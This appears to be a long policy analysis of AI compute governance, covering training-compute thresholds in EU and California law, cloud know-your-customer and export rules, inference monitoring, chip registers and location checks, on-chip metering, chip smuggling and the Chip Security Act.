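The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", a risk serious enough to affect society as a whole. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer may contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold that it considers just as risky.

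The law also applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, and its exemptions for open-source models exclude models with systemic risk. It therefore covers Chinese open-weight developers whose models cross the threshold, though a fine may not deter a company that earns little in Europe.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check it. They expect this evidence to inform later policy and note that the law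 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

These laws need a definition of training compute, but there is no agreed definition. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Pistillo and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that the EU also counts fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after pre-training, and the compute used to generate artificial training data.

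The difference could decide whether the law covers a model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate data and 10^24 for fine-tuning. The usual count includes only pre-training, which is below the EU threshold, but the EU's count includes all three and comes to 1.05 × 10^25, which is above it.

The EU counts some inference compute, such as the compute used to generate training data, but only when it goes into making a new model. Ansari compared existing thresholds and found that neither the EU's nor the revoked federal one places any duty on the compute people use after a model's release. An attacker who gives a model 50 million tokens instead of 2 million may get much further into a network without changing the model's legal status.

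A law could deal with this indirectly by specifying how much inference compute developers must use to test a model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, report that developers increasingly ask what somebody with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. They doubt that a developer can anticipate everything users will achieve, but asking that question is still better than asking what the model does with few resources.

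### Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were under 10^26

The 10^26 threshold may already be too high to cover some of the best models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier and that public estimates of their training compute were typically too high.

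backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less". The post adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. This rules out the simplest explanation for the low numbers, which would be that Anthropic had counted only pre-training.

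A model below 10^26 FLOP would not have required a report under the old federal rule, and it does not require one under SB 53. Anthropic probably remains within the California law, because "most" leaves room for larger models. A reply to the LessWrong post suggests that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, may have used more than 10^26. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and could still cover many of the models below 10^26. For example, a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have legal duties in Europe but not in California.

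The disclosure also bears on an argument about federal law. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for national AI safety legislation, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that it would burden smaller developers, and puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher. But if most recent Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold, and some may have been below it. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare some smaller developers but would miss most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026.

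backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because developers outside the monitored clusters could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than expected. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A developer needs it for experiments as well as for the final training run, so a low total for one model does not mean that somebody with only that much compute could have produced it.

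One alternative to counting compute is to measure the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training. Each laboratory would promise not to go below an agreed loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

A loss threshold has an advantage over a compute threshold because it still applies when better algorithms let a developer reach the same loss with half the compute. However, Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack a network. Loss also does not measure how much a model improves when it runs for longer.

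### A first filter or a substitute for testing

Pistillo and colleagues defend a training-compute threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination, but do not claim that compute measures danger. A regulator can check a developer's compute estimate after training. Because large runs are expensive, a threshold can exempt universities and small companies.

Unexpected abilities strengthen the case for examining large models. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could barely do arithmetic, and performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps partly result from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. Pistillo and colleagues reply that this kind of score often matters in practice. For example, a model that almost breaks into a network may do little harm.

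Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that American policy has turned compute from an indicator of danger into the thing it tries to control. In their view, officials never defined the "weaponisation" they wanted to prevent, so they regulated what they could count. They cite Ukraine's use of small models with millions of parameters on Nvidia's Jetson modules. Another example is a Chinese-made dataset for training a model to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied warships. Both applications need far less than 10^26 FLOP.

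Gupta and Reddie also blame this missing definition for the instability of the rules. The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and announced in May that it would drop the rule, citing the burden on industry and harm to diplomatic relations. In December, the government approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to selected Chinese customers in exchange for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think a definition based on demonstrated harm would have forced officials to explain why the risk had changed. They may be right, but a new administration with different priorities could presumably have abandoned that definition too.

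Gupta and Reddie propose regularly updated tests for abilities useful in weapons, covering data and algorithms as well as compute. Pistillo and colleagues also want governments to look at what a model can do, and the two groups differ mainly over models below the compute threshold. If the threshold is used as a filter and selects a harmless model, the developer wastes some money on tests, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody has to run the test that would have revealed the mistake. Evidence from biology supports Gupta and Reddie here, since the protein-design tool that worried Rivera was about a thousandfold below even the special 10^23 threshold for biological models.

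But tests alone cannot replace the filter yet. Good tests for biological tools barely exist, and running every available test on every model would be impractical. The EU combines a threshold with a power to designate smaller models, which seems the most sensible compromise, although the Commission has to learn about a small model before it can designate it.

A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Testing 200 models with a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which occupied four people for more than a year, would take over 800 years of staff time. Computer-based tests take far less work, but somebody still has to read the results.

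Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* also recommends updating thresholds and adding other measures. Toner distinguishes between the frontier and a fixed capability. Under that distinction, raising the threshold suits a regulator who wants to watch the most advanced developers, but not one who wants to know which models can break into a hospital network.

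### Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies

Training thresholds cover the people who make models. To learn anything about the people who use them, a government has to turn to the companies that sell access to models or chips. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule for these companies would have four steps:

1. *Identify.* The provider establishes who the customer is and, if it is a company, who ultimately owns it.
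2. *Record.* The provider logs how much compute the customer uses and when, and keeps the log for a set time.
3. *Report.* The provider tells the government about certain customers or uses, such as a very large training run.
4. *Refuse.* The provider turns the customer away or closes the account, on its own judgement or on the government's orders.

The first three steps can give the provider or the government a reason to refuse. If a bank loses money to a scam that ran on rented chips, the police could also ask the cloud company whose account was used.

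These steps are easiest to apply to large training runs. A customer who wants 5,000 chips for three months is unusual enough for an employee to check the company's background and ask what the chips are for. The steps are harder to apply to inference, as Ansari notes, because requests are small and numerous and often come from software rather than a person. The company that holds the account may also serve thousands of its own customers, and the model provider may know nothing about them.

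Identity checks would probably deter casual criminals more than state-backed groups, which have the resources to appear legitimate. The group that used Claude for espionage posed as security testers. Asking for proof might have delayed it, but a government can supply convincing documents. Identity checks also do not help when an attacker uses a stolen account or runs an open-weight model on its own hardware.

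The US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud computing in January 2024. It would require American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep records, and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. It would also let the department restrict or bar particular foreign customers. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposed reports on AI training. The proposal's status since then is unclear.

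Some KYC duties have arrived through export controls instead. A chip-export rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires certain licence applicants to show that the company receiving the chips will screen its remote users. Applicants must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries, including companies whose ultimate owners have their headquarters there. The government can therefore learn who will use the chips before the chips leave the United States. These duties apply only to companies that need such a licence, whereas the 2024 proposal would have covered American cloud providers generally.

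### Renting American chips from abroad

For years, American export controls restricted Chinese companies more tightly when they bought advanced chips than when they rented them. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send these chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to an office elsewhere. But the same company could legally rent them from a data centre in another country.

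This gap dates to 2009, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. That year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, decided that export rules did not cover the sale of remote computing. BIS confirmed this in 2014, long before anyone used rented chips to train large language models.

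BIS narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese.

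Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes how the rule defines "significant". It uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Compute is significant above a combined TPP of 12 million. The chip that Sastry and colleagues used to price GPT-4's training performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold works out as:

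12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work as a single system. It is based on the speed of the hardware available to the customers, rather than the number of operations the customers run on it. This makes it easier to check than a training threshold, because the data centre's operator can count chips without inspecting what runs on them.

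The next calculation shows what a customer could do with 760 chips without a licence, again assuming the chips run at 30% of their rated speed.

| Task | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---|
| Training a model with 10^25 FLOP | 17 months |
| Repeating GPT-4's training | Nearly 3 years |
| Running a 30-billion-parameter model for 100 million tokens | Under 30 seconds |

The rule could therefore seriously slow a company that wants to train leading models on rented chips, but it would hardly affect anyone who wants to carry out attacks with a model that is already trained. In a day, the 760 chips could process enough tokens for more than 3,000 intrusion attempts of the length AISI allowed on The Last Ones, or about 300 at a tenth of the assumed efficiency. Renting them would cost roughly $100,000 a day at the price Sastry and colleagues assumed, far more than most of the operations described so far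 would need to spend. The exceptions are the largest surveillance systems, which a Chinese agency would probably run in China.

The strongest argument for the rule as a defence against attacks is that it might delay new Chinese open-weight models, perhaps by five to eight months if it halved a developer's training compute. The delay could be much shorter, depending on how much compute each Chinese company rents abroad and whether it can replace that compute.

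To comply with the rule, data centres have to do much of the work of a KYC scheme. They must find out where each large customer's ultimate parent is headquartered and add up the chips serving all the customers covered. They also have to keep checking, because giving these customers more chips later may require a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest videos or products. A data centre that relies on this exemption presumably needs to know what its customer is running, which is harder to establish than where the parent company is based.

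Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the size of the threshold and the method of adding up chips to be among the main issues. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will divert them. Some transactions with American-owned companies are exempt.

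### Looking for attacks in the volume of use

Under the new export rule, the amount of compute determines who needs a licence. A cloud company might also track compute to look for attacks, by watching for customers whose inference suddenly increases, which would not require reading anyone's data.

Goemans and colleagues think this could work in principle for misuse that benefits from a lot of inference, such as searching for software vulnerabilities. They are less sure it would work in practice, because the amount of compute needed may not be unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice, or may not stay unusual. AISI's results since their paper appeared in June 2026 justify this doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra typically completed the Zero Energy range for $168, which an ordinary software company could easily spend on coding help.

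Even an alarm that detects most attackers would mainly flag honest customers, because they far outnumber attackers. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of whom are attackers. An alarm that detects 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would flag 80 attackers and about 10,000 honest customers, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend combining signals. If a customer's use jumps and a content-screening program also flags that customer, the provider might inspect a small part of the customer's logs, unless the activity fits the known business of a verified user. In the example, requiring a second alarm with the same accuracy would leave 64 attackers and only about 100 innocent customers flagged, provided the two alarms' errors were independent.

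Volume and content alarms would often flag the same innocent customers. A company testing its own network, for example, uses many tokens and sends requests that look like hacking. If half of the customers wrongly flagged for volume also triggered the content alarm, the provider would still have about 5,000 innocent customers to clear. It would then rely mainly on verifying security companies in advance. OpenAI's verification of Kassianik and colleagues shows that a provider can do this, but also that honest researchers may face refusals until the check is complete.

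A cloud company that rents out bare chips can see how busy the chips are but usually not the text that a model reads or writes. Goemans and colleagues suggest that advances in confidential computing, which keeps data protected while a chip processes it, might make content checks possible. The check would run inside the protected environment and reveal only whether it found something. They question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable even then.

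### Which tools exist, and against whom

Many of the tools an inference rule would need are already on the market. Ansari found that fifteen of the study's twenty mechanisms rely on technology that at least one major provider uses. If a law required providers to count tokens, for example, they could mostly use records they already keep for billing.

The technology for a mechanism may be available but unreliable. Ansari also judged each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the company running it, the user, and somebody who modifies it. The table shows a selection and omits the kinds of adversary to which a mechanism does not apply.

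| Mechanism | Commercial basis today | Adversaries against which it is adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticating records of an AI agent's actions | Yes | 5 of 9 |
| Counting tokens per request | Yes | 3 of 6 |
| Limiting how fast a customer sends requests | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Identifying accounts and tracing their requests | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Classifying work by which parts of a model it activates | In about 2 to 3 years | 0 of 8 |
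| Measuring the energy each request uses | No | 0 of 6 |

None of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. In that case, a regulator would depend on the state's own records. Modifying a model can also remove its built-in safeguards, although controls on the platform that hosts it may remain in place.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person checked the readiness ratings for seven mechanisms, agreed with five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. The ratings cover commercial services, and Ansari treats models on private hardware as a gap in coverage.

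Inference rules could still help against ordinary users, since many publicly documented fraud and hacking groups used commercial services. Rules could hold every provider to a minimum standard, so that a criminal banned by one company could not switch to a less careful one. The companies would have to coordinate to get the full benefit, and Goemans and colleagues list coordination between cloud providers as an unsolved problem.

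### What customers and small companies would pay

A token count reveals little about either a customer or an attack. The content of requests is far more informative but also far more private. People share medical questions, legal problems and unpublished business plans with chatbots, so a duty to inspect requests would intrude much more than a duty to report one large training run. Ansari makes the same comparison and adds that the law on monitoring inference is less developed than the technology.

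Some providers already keep logs of customers' requests. According to Ansari's review, OpenAI normally keeps logs for 30 days to detect abuse, while Google keeps them for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. OpenAI lets approved customers opt out of having their content stored. A rule requiring providers to keep every request would end that option, which a hospital or law firm might need to use the service.

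Goemans and colleagues cite criticism that KYC for cloud companies conflicts with other laws, including privacy laws. The conflict may be solvable, since banks check identities under similar laws, but legislators would have to decide what data a provider may collect, how long it may keep the data and who may see it. A central record of who uses AI would also help a government that wants to watch its population.

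A reasonable compromise is to count usage for everyone, verify customers who want large amounts of compute or access to dangerous capabilities, and inspect content only after a specific warning. Goemans and colleagues describe a version of the last step, in which an automated system keeps and examines particular logs only when a highly accurate check indicates certain kinds of misuse, such as pathogen development. This protects most customers' privacy, but it would miss attackers whose requests look harmless.

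The cost to small companies depends on the compute threshold at which each duty begins. Gupta and Reddie argue that large firms can afford reporting, secure facilities and outside evaluators, while smaller laboratories and public-interest researchers often cannot. Sacks objects similarly to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But a training run of that size would cost about $52 million at the price Sastry and colleagues assumed, so a hypothetical $1 million in legal duties would add about 2%. That would still matter to a young company competing with Google, but it is a weak reason to exempt a model that can break into networks.

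The objection is stronger for cloud services. A provider with a few hundred customers needs much of the same software and legal advice as Amazon, but has far less revenue to pay for them. It may respond by refusing customers whose identity is hard to check, such as start-ups in countries with poor company records. Governments can reduce both problems by exempting small amounts of compute, as the 760-chip threshold does, but that would exempt most attackers too.

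## Metering in chips and data centres

The rules described so far depend mostly on records that companies keep themselves. A regulator who doubted a cloud company's count of its chips, or a developer's estimate of its training compute, would need physical evidence of where the chips are and how they have been used.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates 20 ways of getting such evidence or acting on it, which are separate from the 20 mechanisms for governing inference in Ansari's *Beyond Training*. It rates each as "currently deployable", "near-term" (needs engineering but no new research), "requires R&D" (has no working prototype) or "speculative". Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, studied what governments would need to halt dangerous AI work. Their paper, *Technical Requirements for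 Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rates many of the same ideas as high, medium or low in readiness.

The table gives the closest match in each paper for five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it measures | Rating, April 2026 | Rating, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who holds each chip | Near-term | High |
| Location check | How far a chip is from a known point | Near-term in software | Low (secure hardware) |
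| Usage record kept by the chip | Operations performed | Requires R&D | Low |
| Power reading | Electricity a site uses | Deployable for rough estimates | Not rated separately |
| Workload classification | Signs of what kind of job is running | Deployable if the operator cooperates | High |

### Finding the chips

A register would give every advanced chip an identifying number and record each sale, move and disposal, much as inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material. A regulator could use it to work out how much compute an owner might have, but not what the owner does with it.

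Setting up a chip register looks practical because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world made chips of the relevant generations. Chips that left the factory before the register began would be harder to find, so Barnett and colleagues want governments to reconstruct past shipments as well, and to start soon. According to Ansari, investigators can already search customs data for suspicious routes through third countries.

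A register is useful only if somebody checks it against the real chips, and both papers rate inspections as ready. Inspectors could check a random sample rather than every chip. If 500 of a data centre's 10,000 registered chips are missing, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one of them is over 99%. If only eight are missing, about enough to fill one server, the chance is 8%. Inspections would therefore expose a smuggler who takes hundreds of chips but would probably miss the loss of a single server, and one server is all many of the attacks described so far would need.

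A location check works without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip replies with an answer that only its own secret key could produce. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 km of the server. That rules out China, since a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, could not answer in less than 17 milliseconds. It can't distinguish Singapore from Malaysia. A slow connection makes a chip look farther away than it is, so accidental errors mostly hurt honest owners with poor connections. The check assumes that the secret key is still inside the chip.

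Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers worldwide would be enough, and that they would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

Nvidia has since put a version of this into use. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on November 30 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses communication delays and server data to judge whether they are at authorised sites. Ansari's rating for software checks therefore looks right, if a little cautious. The lower rating from 2025 was for secure hardware, which should be harder for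 an owner to fool.

None of this would affect an attacker who rents a chip at an approved address. A chip that doesn't respond might also have been smuggled, broken or switched off.

### Counting operations inside the chip

A usage record kept by the chip is the closest of these mechanisms to a true compute meter. If regulators could trust it, they could add up the operations across a cluster and compare the total with what the developer reported.

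Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022, already has counters that track its operations, memory use, data transfers and power use. They help engineers find faults and were not designed to withstand an owner who wants to mislead an inspector. Ansari thinks they could work for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, but considers them the weakest option against anyone who does not.

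One stronger design would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each would hold an allowance of computation that ran down as the chip worked, and would stop its part of the chip when the allowance ran out. The circuits would take up little space. If there were 10,000 of them with 40,000 transistors each, they would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

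Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it would monitor everything that enters or leaves. One case is easier to protect than thousands of circuits, but a single flaw could defeat it. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this design would slow the chip down.

Neither design exists as a product. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 2.4 × 10^23 after five and a half years. Meters might be in place in time to measure the largest training runs of the early 2030s, but by then a much smaller run could reproduce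 today's capabilities.

The meter would also have to resist tampering by people who own the chip and can work on it in private. Ansari argues that this resistance need not be perfect. A company that only wants to avoid a fee or some paperwork will comply if cheating costs more. A capable state could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but defeating it on thousands, one at a time, would be impractical, and inspectors might find evidence of it afterwards. This is a good argument when the aim is to detect a large training run, but it is much less reassuring about attacks that need only one chip.

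A chip with a trustworthy meter could also enforce a limit. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. That would cripple training, but 10,000 slowed chips would still do the work of 100 normal ones. Running a 30-billion-parameter model at the 30% efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assumed, they could make more than 400 intrusion attempts a day, each using 100 million tokens. An attempt confined to one slowed chip would take over three weeks, which might deter a criminal who needs quick results but not a spy who can wait.

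### Power readings and workload classification

Data centres already have electricity meters, and a reading gives a rough upper limit on compute. Suppose a site draws 25 megawatts for 90 days, excluding cooling. That is enough to run 20,000 leading chips, based on figures from Sastry and colleagues. At 30% of their rated speed, the chips would perform about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train GPT-4.

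The reading shows that the site could have trained such a model, but not that it did. Climate simulation, financial modelling and research on how molecules move can also use a lot of power for a long time. Ansari found no published study of how often people using power readings would mistake such work for AI training, and thinks somebody should measure this before regulators rely on the method. Power use can still help regulators find places to inspect, since infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre.

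Workload classification adds more signals to the power reading. A classifier, usually a small AI model, estimates whether a job is AI training based on how busy the chips' processing cores are, how fast data moves in and out of their memory, and how much data passes between machines. Classifiers tested on data from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

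That figure applies to customers who are not trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested classifiers against an operator who tries to disguise training as other work. Accuracy falls when a customer splits a training run between several cloud companies, because each company can observe only its own part. Ansari adds that training and inference may come to look more alike, which would make even honest customers harder to classify.

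### Why an attack is harder to see than a training run

These weaknesses matter less when a regulator is looking for a giant training run. The table compares GPT-4's training with one intrusion attempt in which a 30-billion-parameter model uses 100 million tokens, assuming the same chips and efficiency for both.

| | Training GPT-4 | One intrusion attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 10^18 FLOP |
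| Chip time | 19 million hours | Under 6 hours |
| Electricity, without cooling | More than 23 million kWh | 7 kWh |

The intrusion attempt uses about as much electricity as an average American home uses in six hours. Even ten times that amount would be too small to notice in a data centre's electricity bill.

Few sites can supply millions of chip-hours, so if power readings do not show whether a site is training a model or simulating the climate, an inspector can visit and ask. A training run of this size also lasts for months, which gives a classifier thousands of hours of data and makes a brief error less important.

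Disguising a job also costs more when the job is large. If hiding a job made it 20% slower, a developer with a $100 million training run would pay an extra $20 million. The same penalty would add $34 to a $168 intrusion, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost on Zero Energy. The intruder would not need a disguise anyway, because even a perfect classifier would label the job as inference, the same label it gives to a chatbot answering homework questions.

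Some proposed hardware would restrict training but deliberately leave inference alone. Barnett and colleagues list chips that can run models but cannot train them efficiently, an idea they rate as medium in readiness. Others have proposed limiting how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody could join thousands of them into a training cluster. Either measure might slow the development of new models but would do little about an attacker who has already downloaded one.

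Barnett and colleagues recognise this problem, and write that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments would need to focus on inference. They hope to exempt consumer computers from monitoring, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous activities take very little compute. For network intrusions, the spread of models like Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that those conditions are already partly met. Their reasoning would therefore lead to monitoring home computers, which Sastry and colleagues reject as too intrusive.

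### Chips that reached China

Tracking chips is a more modest goal than measuring their use, but companies have struggled even with that. American export rules have restricted sales of leading AI chips to China since October 2022, but some chips have still ended up there.

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled vary, partly because prosecutions reveal only the smugglers who were caught. Ansari quotes Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, as saying that most assessments consider the diversion relatively small. The Justice Department has investigated alleged smuggling rings that moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. That sum would buy about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each, enough to repeat GPT-4's training in roughly five months. These chips would be a small share of the whole market, but they would be enough to run a very large number of intrusions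 or fraudulent calls.

Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were being smuggled into China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed computers containing those chips were being smuggled there. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had not publicly acknowledged this before.

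Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of an American investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later discovered that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On December 8, prosecutors announced charges against Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company who works with Megaspeed. The indictment alleges that Shao conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026).

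The Megaspeed case is a reasonable argument for chip registers and inspections. It is a warning sign when a customer avoids questions about particular chips, and a rule could have required Megaspeed to let inspectors check them or lose its supply. Without such a rule, Nvidia could only stop future sales.

Huang said he believed the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after computer manufacturers had bought Nvidia's chips and built them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that a senator also pressed him about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips. He replied that it was difficult to know the end users because they were not his customers. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

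### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

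The bill leaves the choice of mechanism fairly open. A company might install software that reports a chip's location, sign a statement of the chip's location, or allow inspections at the approved address. These options differ greatly in strength, since a smuggler could presumably sign a false statement more easily than fake a prompt reply from a distant chip.

Rehman, who has no legal background, sensibly criticises the bill for calling its inspections "periodic", which does not guarantee that they will be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date could bring chips back for the day or hide evidence of a diversion.

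The chip industry has questioned whether tracking is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing an interview in MIT Technology Review, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia made compulsory for some customers two weeks later, supports Foster's account.

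On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the text includes the Chip Security Act and a bill to block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress was on track to pass the package within days. The package would require businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), written before the House voted.

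If the act passes, it will regulate where chips are. The March version requires only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, so it would not mandate the on-chip counters that still need years of research. The act could make smuggling harder and so delay Chinese developers, including those that publish open-weight models. It would not measure how much compute an attacker uses on a chip in an approved country.

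### Dangers of the meter itself

A mechanism that lets a regulator control a chip remotely might let a hacker do the same. Nvidia made this argument in August 2025, after some policymakers suggested putting kill switches in exported chips. The company said there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

A strong objection to a remote off-switch is that it could make possible a larger attack than the AI-enabled attacks it is meant to prevent. If a hacker or a software fault turned off a million data-centre chips, their owners would lose about $134 million a day in rent at the price Sastry and colleagues assumed. Hospitals, banks and other customers would lose the services that ran on those chips.

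The objection is weaker against a location check, which only needs the chip to answer a message and does not need the power to stop it. Nvidia seems to accept the distinction, since it now requires some customers to use Fleet Intelligence. But a database showing where the world's AI chips are and how busy they are would still be worth stealing. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features as well as back doors, and Huang conceded at the Senate hearing that some customers and countries might not accept the software.

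Advocates of security hardware can partly answer the complaint about secret back doors by publishing the design. The proposal for a sealed processor recommends open-source components so that outside experts can look for flaws before anyone relies on them. Publication would not remove every flaw, and flaws are harder to fix in hardware than in software.

Usage records could also expose trade secrets. A competitor who saw them might learn when a developer began a large training run, how big it was and whether it had failed. Cloud customers would have similar worries about their own work.

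The usual reply is that a meter can report a total without revealing the job. Confidential computing might also let a chip prove a specific claim, such as that a training run stayed below a threshold, without revealing the model or data. The versions that Ansari reviewed did not support jobs spread over several chips, so they could not yet check a large training run. The privacy of such a system is also limited, because an inspector who learns less about the job has to trust the hardware more.

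Whoever controls the meter would gain power over everyone who depends on the chips. If chips needed a licence from Washington to keep running, the American government could threaten to switch off another country's data centres during an unrelated trade dispute. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones. Nuclear inspections are a poor precedent because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors with the consent of the countries that own them and cannot turn the reactors off. A corrupt or authoritarian government could also use a register of chips to favour its friends or suppress independent researchers.

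To reduce this risk, some advocates suggest that a group of governments should share control, with restrictions taking effect only if most or all of them agree. Nobody has yet designed such an arrangement in detail. It would have to specify what happens when a member refuses to respond, and countries that own few chips would have little say. Even the researchers behind the sealed processor doubt that fully automatic checking is feasible, partly because governments would see it as an attack on their sovereignty.

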